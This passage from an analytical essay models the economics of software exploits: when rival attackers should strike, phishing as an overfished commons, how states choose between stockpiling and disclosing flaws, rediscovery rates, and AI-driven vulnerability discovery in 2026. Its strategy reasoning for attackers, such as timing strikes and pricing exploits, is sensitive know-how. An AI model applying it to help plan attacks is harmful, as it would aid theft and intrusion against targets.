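| 90% | Week 0.4 | Week 0.7 | 0.4 victims |
| 100% | Week 0 | Week 0 | 0 |

Even a slight suspicion that it has a rival makes a group strike sooner. A 10% chance of a rival brings the median strike forward by about three weeks, although it reduces the expected gain by only a tenth. The expected gain falls to zero only if the rival is certain to exist.

A group also worries less as time passes without a strike. If it initially put the chance that its rival had the exploit at 50%, its estimate falls to a third by week 3.5. Each group would therefore like the other to think it has nothing. In Hendricks's model, firms that could move first have a reason to build a reputation for being unable to. An attacker who boasted of a new exploit would give any other holder a reason to strike at once.

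New rivals can also appear later. In *Potential Competition in Preemption Games*, Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2010) model two players who enter at secret, random times. Each learns of the other only when that rival moves, which ends the game. They too find that secrecy tends to reduce the loss of profit. They also find that competitive pressure both rises and falls over time. This is plausible for attackers, since a month without an attack is some evidence that nobody else has the flaw, but it also gives others another month to find it.

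Secrecy about the prize does not protect profits the way secrecy about the rival does. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2025) studies firms that know about each other but don't know whether a project is any good. Each firm runs its own tests, which can prove that the project is bad but never that it is good. Only the first to invest can make money.

Suppose two groups have an exploit with a 50% chance of working. An attack costs $60,000 and earns the first group to attack $100,000 if the exploit works. If it doesn't work, each group discovers this by testing at a rate of 0.1 per week. A lone group that discounts the future by 1% a week should test for 28 weeks before attacking, for an expected profit of about $13,700. Two groups that see each other's test results will attack after only two weeks, when the chance that the exploit works has risen to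 60% and the expected profit is zero.

If the groups hide their results, neither knows why the other hasn't attacked. The rival may have found that the exploit is faulty and given up, so winning the race is a bad sign. This gives each group a reason to test for longer, but in the model they still make zero profit, because competition uses up whatever they gain from better information.

### How much sooner

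Both versions of *Researcher's Dilemma* give the example of Charles Darwin, who in 1856 was torn between writing a complete account of natural selection and publishing a short paper to secure priority. He feared a rival but did not know whether one existed. In 1858 he learned from a parcel sent by Alfred Russel Wallace that Wallace had reached the same idea, and he decided to publish a sketch of about a dozen pages instead of the long book.

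In the model, researchers have ideas at random times, and nobody else can see when. Each decides how long to improve an idea before publishing it, and whoever publishes first takes the whole prize. Attackers who find a flaw and then collect victims are in much the same position.

The rule for a lone attacker, g′/g = λ, needs only one change. Let n be the number of attackers, and let μ be the rate at which each of the n − 1 rivals closes the window by striking. The chance that the window is still open after time t is then e^(−[λ + (n − 1)μ]t), so the attacker should strike when

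g′/g = λ + (n − 1)μ

For the group that finds one victim a week, g′/g is 1/t. If λ and μ are both 0.1 per week, one rival moves the best date to strike from week 10 to week 5, and four rivals move it to week 2. The expected gain falls from 3.7 victims to 1.8 with one rival and 0.7 with four. If the group ignored four rivals and waited until week 10, the chance that the window would still be open would be less than 1%.

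This calculation holds the rivals' behaviour fixed. If they have the same fears, they will strike sooner too, but the date need not run back to week 0, although it does for rivals who know about each other. *Researcher's Dilemma* explains why. Suppose that each rival finds the flaw at a constant rate of 0.1 per week and then waits for a set time before using it. If they all shorten that wait from ten weeks to two, every strike comes eight weeks earlier. But once the strikes begin, they still arrive at a rate of 0.1 per week for each rival, because that rate depends on how often rivals find the flaw, so nobody then has a reason to wait less than two weeks.

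A two-week wait for all five attackers is therefore an equilibrium, and the simple calculation is correct. With only two attackers, Bobtcheff and colleagues prove under fairly mild conditions that there is no other equilibrium. The argument depends on secrecy, because if the attackers learned of one another as soon as each found the flaw, they would start racing again.

The rate of discovery matters more than the rivals' impatience. If each of the four rivals found the flaw at a rate of 0.2 per week instead of 0.1, the best wait would fall from 2 weeks to 1.1 weeks. Bobtcheff and colleagues show that if the rate rises over time, perhaps because search tools are improving, those who make a discovery later spend less time developing it, provided that development has not become more rewarding.

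Attackers who gain more from preparation will accept more risk. Suppose that each new victim leads the group to others, so that g(t) = t² and g′/g = 2/t. With four rivals, the best wait is then 4 weeks instead of 2, which is still shorter than the 20 weeks that would be best without rivals.

Rivals may also differ in skill. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that the researcher who has ideas more often always develops them for longer than a slower competitor does, because the fast researcher faces only a slow rival. If one attacker finds 0.3 flaws per week and the other finds 0.05, the rule above gives the better attacker a wait of 6.7 weeks and the weaker one 2.5. The least capable groups may therefore wait the least before striking.

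Some evidence suggests that people respond to hidden competition in this way. The 2013 version of the paper describes a laboratory experiment by Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, in which investors did not know one another's costs. Competition made them invest sooner, and in groups of three the investor with the lowest cost usually moved first. The 2013 version also cites work by Borjas and Doran on the Soviet mathematicians who came to the United States after 1992. American mathematicians whose fields overlapped most with theirs published much less, and their papers were cited less. The fall in quality fits the prediction that people rush when they face stronger rivals. But the newcomers may also have taken jobs, journal space and good problems, which would lower both quantity and quality even if no one rushed. Neither study involved attackers, whose preparation time is much harder to observe.

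### A growing market in exploits

Many people search for software flaws in order to sell them, so rivals can affect an attacker who doesn't know them. When Axelrod and Iliev wrote in 2014, software makers such as Microsoft were paying rewards for flaws in their own products, but most of the trade was discreet. The most valuable exploits reportedly sold for more than $100,000, and the largest buyer was the American government. The supply of flaws showed no sign of running out. In three years, researchers had found more than 400 serious problems in the Firefox browser and more than 800 in Chrome, and new versions kept adding code that might contain more.

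Axelrod and Iliev predict four effects as people put more effort into this search. First, Persistence falls, because someone else is more likely to find the same flaw and sell it to a potential target before the owner has used it. Second, owners become willing to use a capability for lower stakes, because one that may soon disappear is less worth saving. Third, they therefore use it earlier. Fourth, the price of exploits falls, because more are for sale and each is worth less to its buyer.

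The die example illustrates the size of these effects. Take a capability with a Persistence of 0.8 and a Stealth of 0.4, which its owner should use on a roll of 3 or more. Suppose new searchers have a one-in-four chance each year of finding the flaw and getting it repaired, whether or not the owner has used the capability. Persistence then falls to 0.6 and Stealth to 0.3. The best threshold drops from 3 to 2, so the chance of a strike in the first year rises from 67% to 83%. The value of the capability falls by about 16%, from 5.77 to 4.87.

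The first three predictions follow from the model as long as Stealth does not fall much faster than Persistence. If more searching mainly helped defenders notice attacks, Stealth would fall and the owner would have a reason to wait for higher stakes. The prediction about prices is less certain because it assumes that demand stays fixed. A market can also grow because more governments want to buy, and prices might then rise even though each exploit lasts less time.

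Axelrod and Iliev consider a second finder who sells the flaw to the target. If the second finder sells it to another attacker instead, the flaw stays open for now, but its first owner has a rival who may strike at any time. A seller can also create a rival by selling the same exploit twice. In the race between two criminal groups, a buyer who thinks there is a 50% chance that the other group has bought the same exploit can expect 1.8 victims instead of 3.7, and should therefore offer no more than half the price of an exclusive sale.

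## Whether rivalry between attackers helps or harms their targets

A race between attackers cuts their profits, but it doesn't necessarily save the target money. In the payment-network example, a lone group would break in during week 6 and steal $84,000 before the owner replaced the network in week 20. Two rival groups would break in during weeks 4 and 8 and steal $120,000 in total, so the rivalry would cost the owner another $36,000. If the first strike closes the window, targets do much better, because two groups that know about each other strike before either has found any victims.

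### Phishing as an overfished sea

Phishers trick people into typing their passwords into fake websites. In *A Profitless Endeavor*, Herley and Florêncio (2008) argued that the average phisher earns very little, contrary to newspaper accounts of easy money, because phishers compete for the same victims, as fishermen compete for the same fish in waters open to everyone.

Their argument starts with the pool of money that phishers can reach. The pool regrows over time, but more slowly as it nears its limit, which is at most all the money in online accounts. If phishers take only what regrows, they can take the same amount every year. This sustainable amount is small when there is little phishing, rises to a peak as phishing increases, and then falls because heavy phishing leaves too little money to regrow. A theft may also shrink the pool by more than the stolen sum, because the victim becomes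 more careful with the rest.

Each new phisher reduces what the others earn but has no reason to care. People keep joining until the average return from phishing falls to what they could earn from other work. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons.

Suppose that E units of effort bring in aE − bE² a year, and that each unit costs c, including the wages the phisher could have earned elsewhere. A sole owner of the pool would choose the effort that makes total takings minus total cost as large as possible, which is

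E = (a − c)/(2b)

With open access, people join until the average takings per unit, a − bE, equal c. This gives

E = (a − c)/b

which is exactly twice as much effort. Total takings are (a² − c²)/(4b) for the sole owner and c(a − c)/b with open access. Dividing the second by the first gives 4c/(a + c), which is less than 1 if c is below a/3 and more than 1 if c is above it. Competition between phishers therefore reduces theft only when phishing is cheap.

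The table shows four cases with a = 10 and b = 1.

| Cost per unit of effort | Sole owner's effort | Sole owner's takings | Open-access effort | Open-access takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 24.75 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 21 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 18.75 | 5 | 25 |

Competition reduces theft by a third when a unit of effort costs 2, but raises it by a third when a unit costs 5. The phishers' combined profit falls to zero in both cases, from 16 in the first and 6.25 in the second.

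If cheaper tools cut the cost from 2 to 1, a sole owner steals slightly more, but competing phishers steal much less in total because so many more people join in. Herley and Florêncio therefore read the growing volume of phishing email as a sign of failure and thought that total losses were probably falling. In this version of the model, a lower cost c reduces the total stolen by competing phishers only while c is below a/2. If the cost falls from 8 to 5, their total rises from 16 to 25.

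### How strong the evidence is

Herley and Florêncio estimated that phishing cost Americans about $61 million a year. Two measurements that did not rely on surveys suggested that about 0.37% of internet users typed a password into a phishing site each year. Herley and Florêncio applied this rate to 165 million American users, assumed that half of those caught had an account broken into, and put each victim's loss at $200. The research firm Gartner's estimate was about 50 times as high. Herley and Florêncio's total works out to about $540 for each of the 113,000 participants another study had counted in an underground market for stolen data.

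The $200 was the median loss in Gartner's survey, but a total depends on the average loss, which was $886. Herley and Florêncio had good reason to distrust averages. In a survey for the Federal Trade Commission, one person's claim to have lost $485,000 would have raised the estimated national cost of identity theft from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion. However, a few victims may really lose a great deal, and the median doesn't reflect the size of their losses. Using the average would give an estimate of about $270 million, still only about a tenth of Gartner's.

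Herley and Florêncio argue that competition could have used up the profits from phishing by 2008, even though phishing was still new, because lucrative opportunities rarely last long. English privateers who plundered Spanish and French ships from 1625 made unusual profits, but these disappeared within four years. More than 100,000 people set out for the Klondike in the six months after news of its gold reached Seattle in July 1897, and by the summer of 1899 the gold was largely gone.

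Phishing could continue even if phishers earn little. Many may give up, but stories of easy money attract others to replace them. Herley and Florêncio suggest that experienced phishers earn more by selling tools and services to these newcomers than by phishing. Newcomers who overestimate their earnings may also push the total return below the total cost. For example, if each unit of effort costs 2 but people keep joining until it brings in an average of only 1, nine units cost 18 and bring in 9.

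The evidence better supports the claim that the average phisher is poor than the claim that competition protects victims. Open access drives profits to zero at every cost in the table, including those at which it increases theft. Herley and Florêncio thought phishers had passed the level of effort at which total theft peaks, since Gartner estimated that two thirds of the population had already received phishing emails. Even if they were right, competition may not have reduced theft. At a cost of 4, competing phishers put in 6 units of effort, which is beyond the peak at 5, and they still steal more than a sole owner would. To find out whether competition reduced theft, we would need to know the cost of phishing relative to the first, easiest takings, and Herley and Florêncio did not try to measure the pool.

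The comparison with fishing also fits thieves better than spies. Once a criminal empties a bank account, nothing is left for the next one, but two intelligence services can copy the same files, and each copy may be worth nearly as much as if it were the only one. In the model, b would then be close to zero, and each additional spy would add to the damage without reducing what the others could take.

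### The cost of more attempts

Besides losing what attackers take, targets pay for spam filters, security staff and the repair of damaged systems. They pay some of these costs even when an attack fails. Since open access doubles the phishers' effort, it may roughly double these costs too.

Let h be the cost to targets of each unit of the attackers' effort, apart from theft. The total harm is then

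aE − bE² + hE

and competition reduces it only if

3c + 2h < a

With a = 10, b = 1 and c = 2, competition reduces theft from 24 to 16. If h is 2, competition also raises the cost of defence and clean-up from 8 to 16, so the total is 32 either way. If h is 3, the total rises from 36 to 40. In this example, competition stops helping targets once they spend a dollar on defence and clean-up for every dollar's worth of effort by the phishers.

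Herley and Florêncio accept that phishing does harm beyond the stolen money, and that this may be the greater harm. If theft were the only harm, they point out, we could reduce it by encouraging as many people as possible to phish. They consider the loss of trust in email and online shopping more serious than the theft, but do not quantify it. If they are right, h is large, and the benefit of competition may disappear even where phishing is very cheap.

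The formula leaves out the lasting value of some defensive spending. A company that installs its overdue patches after a careless gang attacks it may also shut out a quieter intruder. Each additional attacker then does some harm but also makes the target more likely to learn that it has a problem.

### Exploits that change hands

An attacker who uses an exploit can also create a new rival, because a target that records the attack may be able to recover the exploit and use it against somebody else. Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues call this a ricochet attack in *How Shall We Play a Game?*. Their 2017 model is a game of many rounds between two states. A state can learn of a flaw by finding it, by catching the other state's attack or by working it out from the other state's patch. It can then attack, keep the flaw for later or release a patch. Neither state can see what the other has found,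 but each knows how skilled the other is.

In one example, the first state gains 2 in each round it attacks and loses 20 in each round the second state attacks. The second state has a 90% chance of catching an attack and being able to reuse the exploit in the next round. By attacking once, the first state would therefore gain 2 but lose an average of 18 in the next round alone. Ignoring later rounds, attacking would be worthwhile only if the second state's chance of catching and being able to reuse the exploit were below 10%.

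In this example, Bao and colleagues conclude that both states should release a patch as soon as they find a flaw. Without the possibility of ricochets, both states attack as soon as they can. If ricochets remain possible but the second state is slower to patch its machines, the first state prefers to attack, because some of the second state's machines will still be vulnerable after the first has patched its own. Restraint in the example therefore requires both a credible threat of retaliation and fast patching.

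A state can release a patch as part of a plan to attack. In another example, the first state has more to lose than the second but repairs its machines much faster. Its best plan is to release a patch, fix its own machines and attack two rounds later. After the release, an attack can no longer reveal the vulnerability, so the second state should attack as soon as it has a working exploit and continue until the first has finished its repairs.

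Bao and colleagues also applied their method to the records of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automated hacking systems organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The team Shellphish came third with 254,452 points. Bao and colleagues calculated that their strategy would have earned the team 268,543 points and second place, which was worth another $250,000. But they assumed that the other teams would have behaved the same way, and their strategy included withdrawing some patches that hurt the team's score. The result shows that planning can improve a team's score, but it is not good evidence that fear of ricochets restrains attackers.

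That fear should matter most to states, which have their own hospitals, companies and ministries to protect. A gang such as Clop has few computers to lose and isn't harmed when others use an exploit it has revealed. The model cannot measure the damage they do, because in it one state's gain is always the other's loss, so the total is always zero, and it leaves out people in other countries who use the same software.

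These outsiders can suffer greatly, as happened with EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly used it for years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. In May the WannaCry attack used it to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries, locking users' files and disrupting British hospitals. In June the NotPetya attack, which also used EternalBlue, began in Ukraine and spread to companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

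EternalBlue reached these attackers through a leak, so it was not a ricochet in Bao and colleagues' sense. An agency could lose an exploit this way even if it never used it. The consequences for targets were still much like those of a ricochet, because one state's exploit became available to its rivals and anyone else who wanted it. The patch was two months old when WannaCry struck, but many owners had not installed it. If the NSA had reported the flaw earlier, owners would have had longer to install the patch before the exploit became public.

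### Exploiting a flaw or reporting it

A government that finds a flaw in widely used software can exploit it against other countries or report it to protect its own. According to Bao and colleagues, the NSA said it disclosed 91% of the zero-days it discovered. They point out that the agency didn't say whether it had used any of those flaws before disclosing them.

*Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) analyses two games in which two rival countries depend on the same software. A country that finds a flaw must either keep it secret or disclose it, without knowing whether its rival already has it. Disclosure leads to an immediate patch that protects both countries.

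Nobody attacks in the first game, but a country benefits from having a weapon that its rival lacks. If only one country holds a flaw, it gains 1 and its rival loses 1. If both hold it, these effects cancel out. While the flaw remains open, each country also suffers a social cost, δ, because criminals and others may exploit it. If either country discloses the flaw, both get 0.

Suppose that the countries are equally skilled and the rival always stockpiles. There is a one-in-four chance that only the first country finds the flaw, in which case stockpiling earns it 1 − δ and disclosure earns it nothing. There is a one-in-two chance that both find the flaw. Stockpiling then costs the first country δ, which it could have avoided by disclosing. In the remaining cases only the rival finds the flaw, so the first country has no choice to make. Stockpiling is at least as good as disclosure if

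(1 − δ)/4 ≥ δ/2

or, in other words, if δ is no more than 1/3. Below that level both countries stockpile, and each loses δ on average. Both would be better off if both disclosed, but neither can rely on the other to do so. If one country always discloses, the other should stockpile. The worst that can then happen is that the first country also finds the flaw and has it fixed.

Moore and colleagues find that mutual disclosure is an equilibrium only when δ is 1, meaning that even a country that alone holds a vulnerability gains nothing from it. When δ is between 1/3 and 1, one of two equally skilled countries discloses and the other stockpiles.

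If one country is more skilled, the weaker one switches from stockpiling flaws to disclosing them at a lower δ. Suppose the stronger country has a 70% chance of finding a flaw first, and the same chance of rediscovering a flaw that its rival found first. Against a rival that stockpiles, the stronger country will also stockpile if δ is up to about 0.54, but the weaker country will do so only up to about 0.18. Between these values, only the weaker country discloses. Moore and colleagues therefore suggest that dominance by one country might be safer than equality, though they acknowledge that a country that rarely finds flaws has few to disclose.

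The games also show how additional searching can protect targets, since a country has little reason to keep a flaw secret if its rival probably knows about it too. Moore and colleagues separate the chance of rediscovery from the countries' skill. If two equally skilled countries each have a 10% chance of rediscovering the other's flaws, both will stockpile for any δ up to 0.82. The limit falls to 0.33 with a 50% chance and to 0.05 with a 90% chance.

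Moore and colleagues thought 10% was closer to the truth for Windows, and therefore predicted aggressive stockpiling. They expected more restraint with industrial control systems, which many people already knew were poorly secured, and noted that there had been few if any reported attacks on them. But Stuxnet was discovered the same year, and attackers later cut off power in parts of Ukraine.

In the second game, the countries use the flaws they keep. If both find the same flaw, the first to strike gains 1 and the other loses 1. There is no separate social cost. Two equally skilled countries will both attack if each has an even chance of striking first. But a country that expects to lose at least three quarters of these races should disclose the flaw, because a patch is better than giving a faster rival the chance to attack. Fear of being second makes some attackers strike sooner, but it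 can also lead a slower country to disclose the flaw instead of using it. In this game too, the countries never both disclose.

Bao and colleagues' example of two states that both release patches shows that this conclusion depends on the rules. Moore and colleagues allow only one decision per flaw and assume that an attack never endangers the attacker. Bao and colleagues add repeated decisions, gradual repairs and ricochets, and in some cases peace becomes the best choice for both states. Each result depends on numbers the researchers chose, so we can't use either to determine how often real governments should disclose flaws. But the ricochet game shows that a government that ignores the danger to its own computers will attack too readily.

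*Disclose or Exploit?*, by Chen, Han and colleagues, models two states that can each exploit a flaw for some time and then disclose it. The first to disclose ends the other's attacks and earns a reward, which represents its reputation and the protection of its own companies and users. Suppose that exploiting the flaw gains a state 2 units a week and that disclosing it first is worth 50. The state should then disclose if the chance of its rival doing so exceeds 4% per week, because waiting another week would, on average, lose it more than it gains.

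Rivalry of this kind helps targets by shortening attacks. But Chen and colleagues' payoffs omit the damage a rival does while it exploits the flaw. Including it would give a state another reason to disclose early. They also assume that disclosure ends all exploitation, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

### Competition from honest researchers

Governments may want both to exploit flaws and to fix them, but many independent searchers want to do only one or the other. Some report the flaws they find, perhaps for a small reward, and others sell them to criminals or use them to steal. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) study which systems these two groups choose to search. The title refers to the belief that hiding how a system works makes it safer.

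In the model, each hacker searches one system and hopes to be the first to find a flaw there. A hacker's chance of success rises with skill and falls with each additional rival. Anyone can freely examine open systems, while studying closed ones takes time and money or carries legal risk. Malicious hackers tend to value a flaw more, because they can earn more from exploiting it than others can from reporting it.

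Suppose a hacker has a 10% chance of being the first to find a flaw in a crowded open system and a 30% chance in a closed one, which costs $2,000 to examine. A criminal who could earn $50,000 from a flaw expects to make $5,000 on the open system and $13,000 on the closed one, after costs. A researcher who would receive $5,000 for reporting it expects to make $500 on the open system and lose $500 on the closed one. Only hackers who could earn more than $10,000 from a flaw will choose the closed system, and most of them are likely to be criminals.

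Crowding makes this sorting stronger. If twice as many hackers search each system and each hacker's chance of success halves, a flaw must be worth more than $20,000 to justify the cost of searching the closed system. Some researchers who would otherwise have examined that system look elsewhere, while the best-paid criminals stay.

Park and Park prove that when somebody finds a flaw, the finder is more likely to be a criminal if the system is closed. With one open and one closed system, this is true in every equilibrium, however many hackers there are on average. But a closed system might still be safer overall, because there may be nobody searching it. Suppose that criminals are the first to find a flaw in the open system 20% of the time, and that when somebody finds a flaw in the closed system, the first finder is a criminal 30% of the time. If the closed system attracts one searcher on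 average, there is a 37% chance that it attracts nobody, so criminals find a flaw first only 19% of the time. With five searchers on average, the chance that nobody looks is less than 1%, and criminals find a flaw first almost 30% of the time.

The stronger theorem, that criminals are more likely to win a closed system even counting cases in which nobody wins, therefore holds only if there are enough hackers. It also assumes that criminals and honest researchers are equally skilled and that criminals generally expect higher rewards. This difference in rewards must hold even among the best-paid hackers, because only they choose closed systems when there is a lot of competition. Examining an open system must also cost at least some honest researchers nothing.

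Park and Park calculate how many hackers would be enough if one in five were a criminal and the two systems were equally valuable. If criminals valued a flaw twice as much as researchers did on average, the number would be between 6 and 28, depending on the cost of searching the closed system and on how much skill mattered. If criminals valued it only about 5% more, the number would be between 15 and 4,303. The theorem is therefore most convincing where crime pays much better than reporting flaws. Park and Park used ChatGPT to compute these numbers, which are cautious upper limits, and checked them with a separate program.

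If every hacker has to pay something to search an open system, the theorem may fail when the number of hackers is very large. Only the best-paid hackers would then search either open or closed systems, so the difference between them could disappear. Park and Park expect open systems to remain safer with realistic numbers of hackers, but they do not prove it. However, they expect AI tools to bring in more searchers. If the tools also made reported flaws less likely to be fixed, or made flaws easier to exploit, they say closed systems would look even worse by comparison.

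The model also stops at the first discovery, so it counts a flaw as harmless once an honest researcher has found it. In practice, the researcher's report may lead to a patch that shows other attackers where the flaw was, and the harm then depends on the patch lag. When a criminal finds the flaw first, the model makes the opposite error and treats the system as lost. A researcher who finds the same flaw a week later could still prevent most of the damage if the criminal is waiting for a better moment to strike.

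## How long an unused capability lasts

A criminal who saves a flaw for a better moment risks an honest researcher reporting it first. Those who advise waiting tend to assume a much lower closing rate than those who advise haste, so two people could accept all the same formulas and still give opposite advice. In one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples, a capability has a yearly Persistence of 0.8, equivalent to a closing rate of about 0.004 per week and an average window of four and a half years. The group that finds one victim a week faces a closing rate of 0.1 per week, which leaves its exploit about a 0.6% chance of still working after a year.

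A window can close in more than one way, but researchers have mostly tried to measure rediscovery. Some count how often two people report the same flaw. Others take a set of secret flaws and see how many become public.

### Estimates from before AI search

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers regularly audit its code. They traced the flaws reported over seven and a half years back to the versions that introduced them. About 62% were already in the code when the period began. Reports of these old flaws slowly became rarer, and half of the flaws took at least 2.6 years to be reported. If flaws were reported at a constant rate, each would have a 77% chance of remaining unreported for a year. The true figure was probably higher, because the study could count only flaws that were eventually reported. In *SoK*, a review of AI's role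 in finding flaws, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) contrast this result with another study that found no clear depletion of flaws in mature software.

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) studied programmes that pay people to report flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Axelrod and Iliev cite the study's finding that only about 3–5% of the flaws were independently rediscovered over three years, and conclude from it that Persistence was close to 1. Spread evenly over the three years, these figures give a yearly Persistence of 0.98 to 0.99.

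This estimate is probably too high. The study lasted three years, but most flaws would have stayed open for much less time, because the makers repair reported flaws. If a typical flaw stayed open for two months after the first report, a 4% chance of a second report in that time would be equivalent to about 22% a year, which would make Persistence 0.78.

The RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) avoided this problem by using flaws that nobody had reported. Ablon and Bogart obtained data on more than 200 exploits that a private group had held at various times between 2002 and 2016, and compared them with public records. They estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stock within a year, so Persistence was about 0.94. Lbath and colleagues still cite a figure of 5.7%. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on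 average, which would mean a Persistence of only 0.87 if exploits were closed at a constant rate.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found much more rediscovery. It used public records of more than 4,300 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. Between 15% and 20% of the flaws had at least two independent finders within a year, which implies a Persistence of 0.80 to 0.85. For Android, the share was about 14% within 60 days, 20% within 90 days and just over 21% within 120 days. Rediscovery would level off like this if repairs stopped duplicate reports. A flaw that nobody reports stays open longer, so its chance of rediscovery over a full year may be higher than these figures suggest.

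### Why the estimates differ

Public reward programmes attract many people to the same few products, who often find the same easy flaws. A private group has a reason to collect flaws that others are likely to miss. If an outsider reports a flaw before the group has finished its exploit, that flaw may never enter the group's stock. Both effects make the flaws in a private stock look more durable than the average flaw.

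RAND could also see only rediscoveries that became public. If a foreign intelligence service had found one of these flaws and kept it secret, RAND would have counted the flaw as undiscovered. This is the right way to measure Persistence, because the first attacker can still use the flaw, but it underestimates how often an attacker has a rival.

*Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026) describes a Windows flaw from 2009 that had at least six independent finders, and points out that others may have found it and said nothing. *Taking Stock* and the Chrome and Firefox study also cover popular products, where collisions should be most common. If an attacker has a flaw in an obscure industrial program, far fewer people may be looking for it.

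All four studies also predate AI systems that can search for flaws by themselves. They describe a time when flaws were found by human experts and by fuzzers, programs that feed other software many unusual inputs until something breaks.

### The same flaws on the same day

By April 2026 AI systems were searching for software flaws on a very large scale. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and browsers, and that the firm AISLE had found 12 in OpenSSL, including one dating from 1998. Lbath and colleagues find that the number of published flaws more than doubled in 2026. Reports of severe flaws at least a decade old in widely used code became several times more common. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the maintainer of the file-copying program rclone,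 who received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026.

Maintainers say that people are finding the same flaws, which a large number of discoveries would not prove by itself. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a mailing-list discussion from April and May 2026, Clemens Lang wrote that several independent groups using AI had reported the same flaw while it was still secret. Greg KH (2026), a senior developer of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), replied that different groups were sending the kernel team duplicate reports within just a few days.

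An AI security vendor in the same discussion had seen little evidence of duplicates. It had sent about a dozen reports to one project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. Bachmeyer (2026) answered that many maintainers had probably stopped replying to bad AI-generated reports, so their silence proved little. Bachmeyer also preferred to trust people who handle the reports every day. That is reasonable, but maintainers remember the duplicates that waste their time, and nobody in the discussion said what share of all flaws had a second finder.

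### The end of some embargoes

An embargo is an agreement to keep a reported flaw secret until a fix is ready. Lbath and colleagues note that the practice rests on the assumption that others are unlikely to find the flaw in the meantime. Stanley (2026), who coordinates security reports for several large projects with a 90-day limit, was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw an AI system had found, and to stop keeping such flaws secret. Bachmeyer added that secrecy slows repairs. When someone else finds the flaw during an embargo, the project gets a duplicate report if the finder is an honest researcher and may face an attack if the finder is a criminal.

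The Linux kernel's developers changed their rules for reporting security bugs in May 2026. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, proposed treating any security bug found by AI as public (quoted in Peisach, 2026). Two days later Tarreau (2026) drafted the new wording. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, people who use AI to find a bug must now treat it as public, because several researchers find such bugs, "often on the same day". They must still withhold any code that triggers the bug. TechRadar's *Almost entirely unmanageable* quotes Torvalds complaining of "enormous duplication" by people using the same tools.

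The kernel's developers never allowed long embargoes. They still hold back a finished fix for at most 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases. Other projects still take much longer to release fixes. According to a timeline that Willison reproduces, the firm Wiz used AI tools to find a flaw in the web programming language PHP on 19 August 2026, and a patched version came out on 21 October. An attacker who secretly knew of the same flaw would have had nine more weeks to use it. Others may therefore rediscover an attacker's flaw much faster than before, while the attacker loses the use of it only a little sooner. Lbath and colleagues find no noticeable change so far in the time from report to fix.

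A hint may also be enough to expose a secret flaw. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, described such a case in August 2026. According to OCaml's *OSEC-2026-16* (2026), the project received a report of a flaw on 11 August, published a proposed fix for discussion on 14 August and released the fix on 20 August. Willison quotes Madhavapeddy as saying that somebody began probing his website for the flaw about ten minutes after the proposal appeared. Madhavapeddy then found that his own AI agents could find the flaw from a rough idea of it. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, adds that one model refused the task, but another wrote a working exploit in under a minute.

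Schneier concluded in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) that "a mere rumor" of an exploit is enough for an AI agent to find it. Willison agreed with Madhavapeddy that such speed appears incompatible with how open-source projects handle embargoes.

The case is weaker evidence about flaws that nobody is discussing. The probes came after a proposed fix was public, so they show how quickly attackers can follow a clue. Madhavapeddy also knew what the flaw was, so he could point his agents at the right code and recognise a correct answer. An attacker who keeps completely quiet creates no rumour, but once an honest researcher reports the same flaw, many more people know about it. Jericho estimates that a couple of dozen people at a single company may see one report. In May 2026 an outsider worked out a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag from a public fix and published an exploit five days before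 the embargo was due to end.

### If there are too many flaws to exhaust

Two searchers will seldom find the same flaw if there are enough of them. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* argues that people used to assume flaws were sparse only because their tools found them slowly. In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks searching Firefox for flaws and produced 112 separate bug reports, although experts had been checking the browser for decades.

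Suppose that a program has N flaws, all equally easy to find, and that each of m other searchers finds k of them a year and gets them repaired. The chance that a particular flaw lasts the year is

P = (1 − k/N)^m

With 10,000 flaws and one other searcher who finds 100 a year, Persistence is 0.99. With 50 such searchers, it is 0.61. If better tools let each of the 50 find 1,000 flaws a year, it falls to about 0.005. A large pool of flaws therefore protects a secret only if it is large compared with the number that all the other searchers combined find each year.

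The formula also assumes that searchers pick flaws at random. If they all use similar tools, they will tend to find the same ones first, and the remaining flaws will last longer than the formula predicts. Tests of AI systems give some idea of how much their findings overlap. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether other models could find six bugs linked to Claude Mythos. GPT-5.5 found the intended bug in 5 of 18 attempts, covering three of the six bugs, and Claude Opus 4.7 found it in 1 of 18. *HoF-Bench* (2026) reports that AI systems can rediscover most of a set of AI-discovered flaws, though no single run finds them all. Repeated runs helped, and using several different models helped more, because each model missed different flaws. That test supplied the faulty files, so it was easier than searching a whole program.

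*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 12 parts of Windows without giving them the source code or any hints. The models found more than 200 flaws, and 146 of them still worked on a version of Windows released nine months after the one searched. In 77 of 110 cases where a model found one of these unknown flaws, another model had already inspected the same piece of code and never reported a flaw there.

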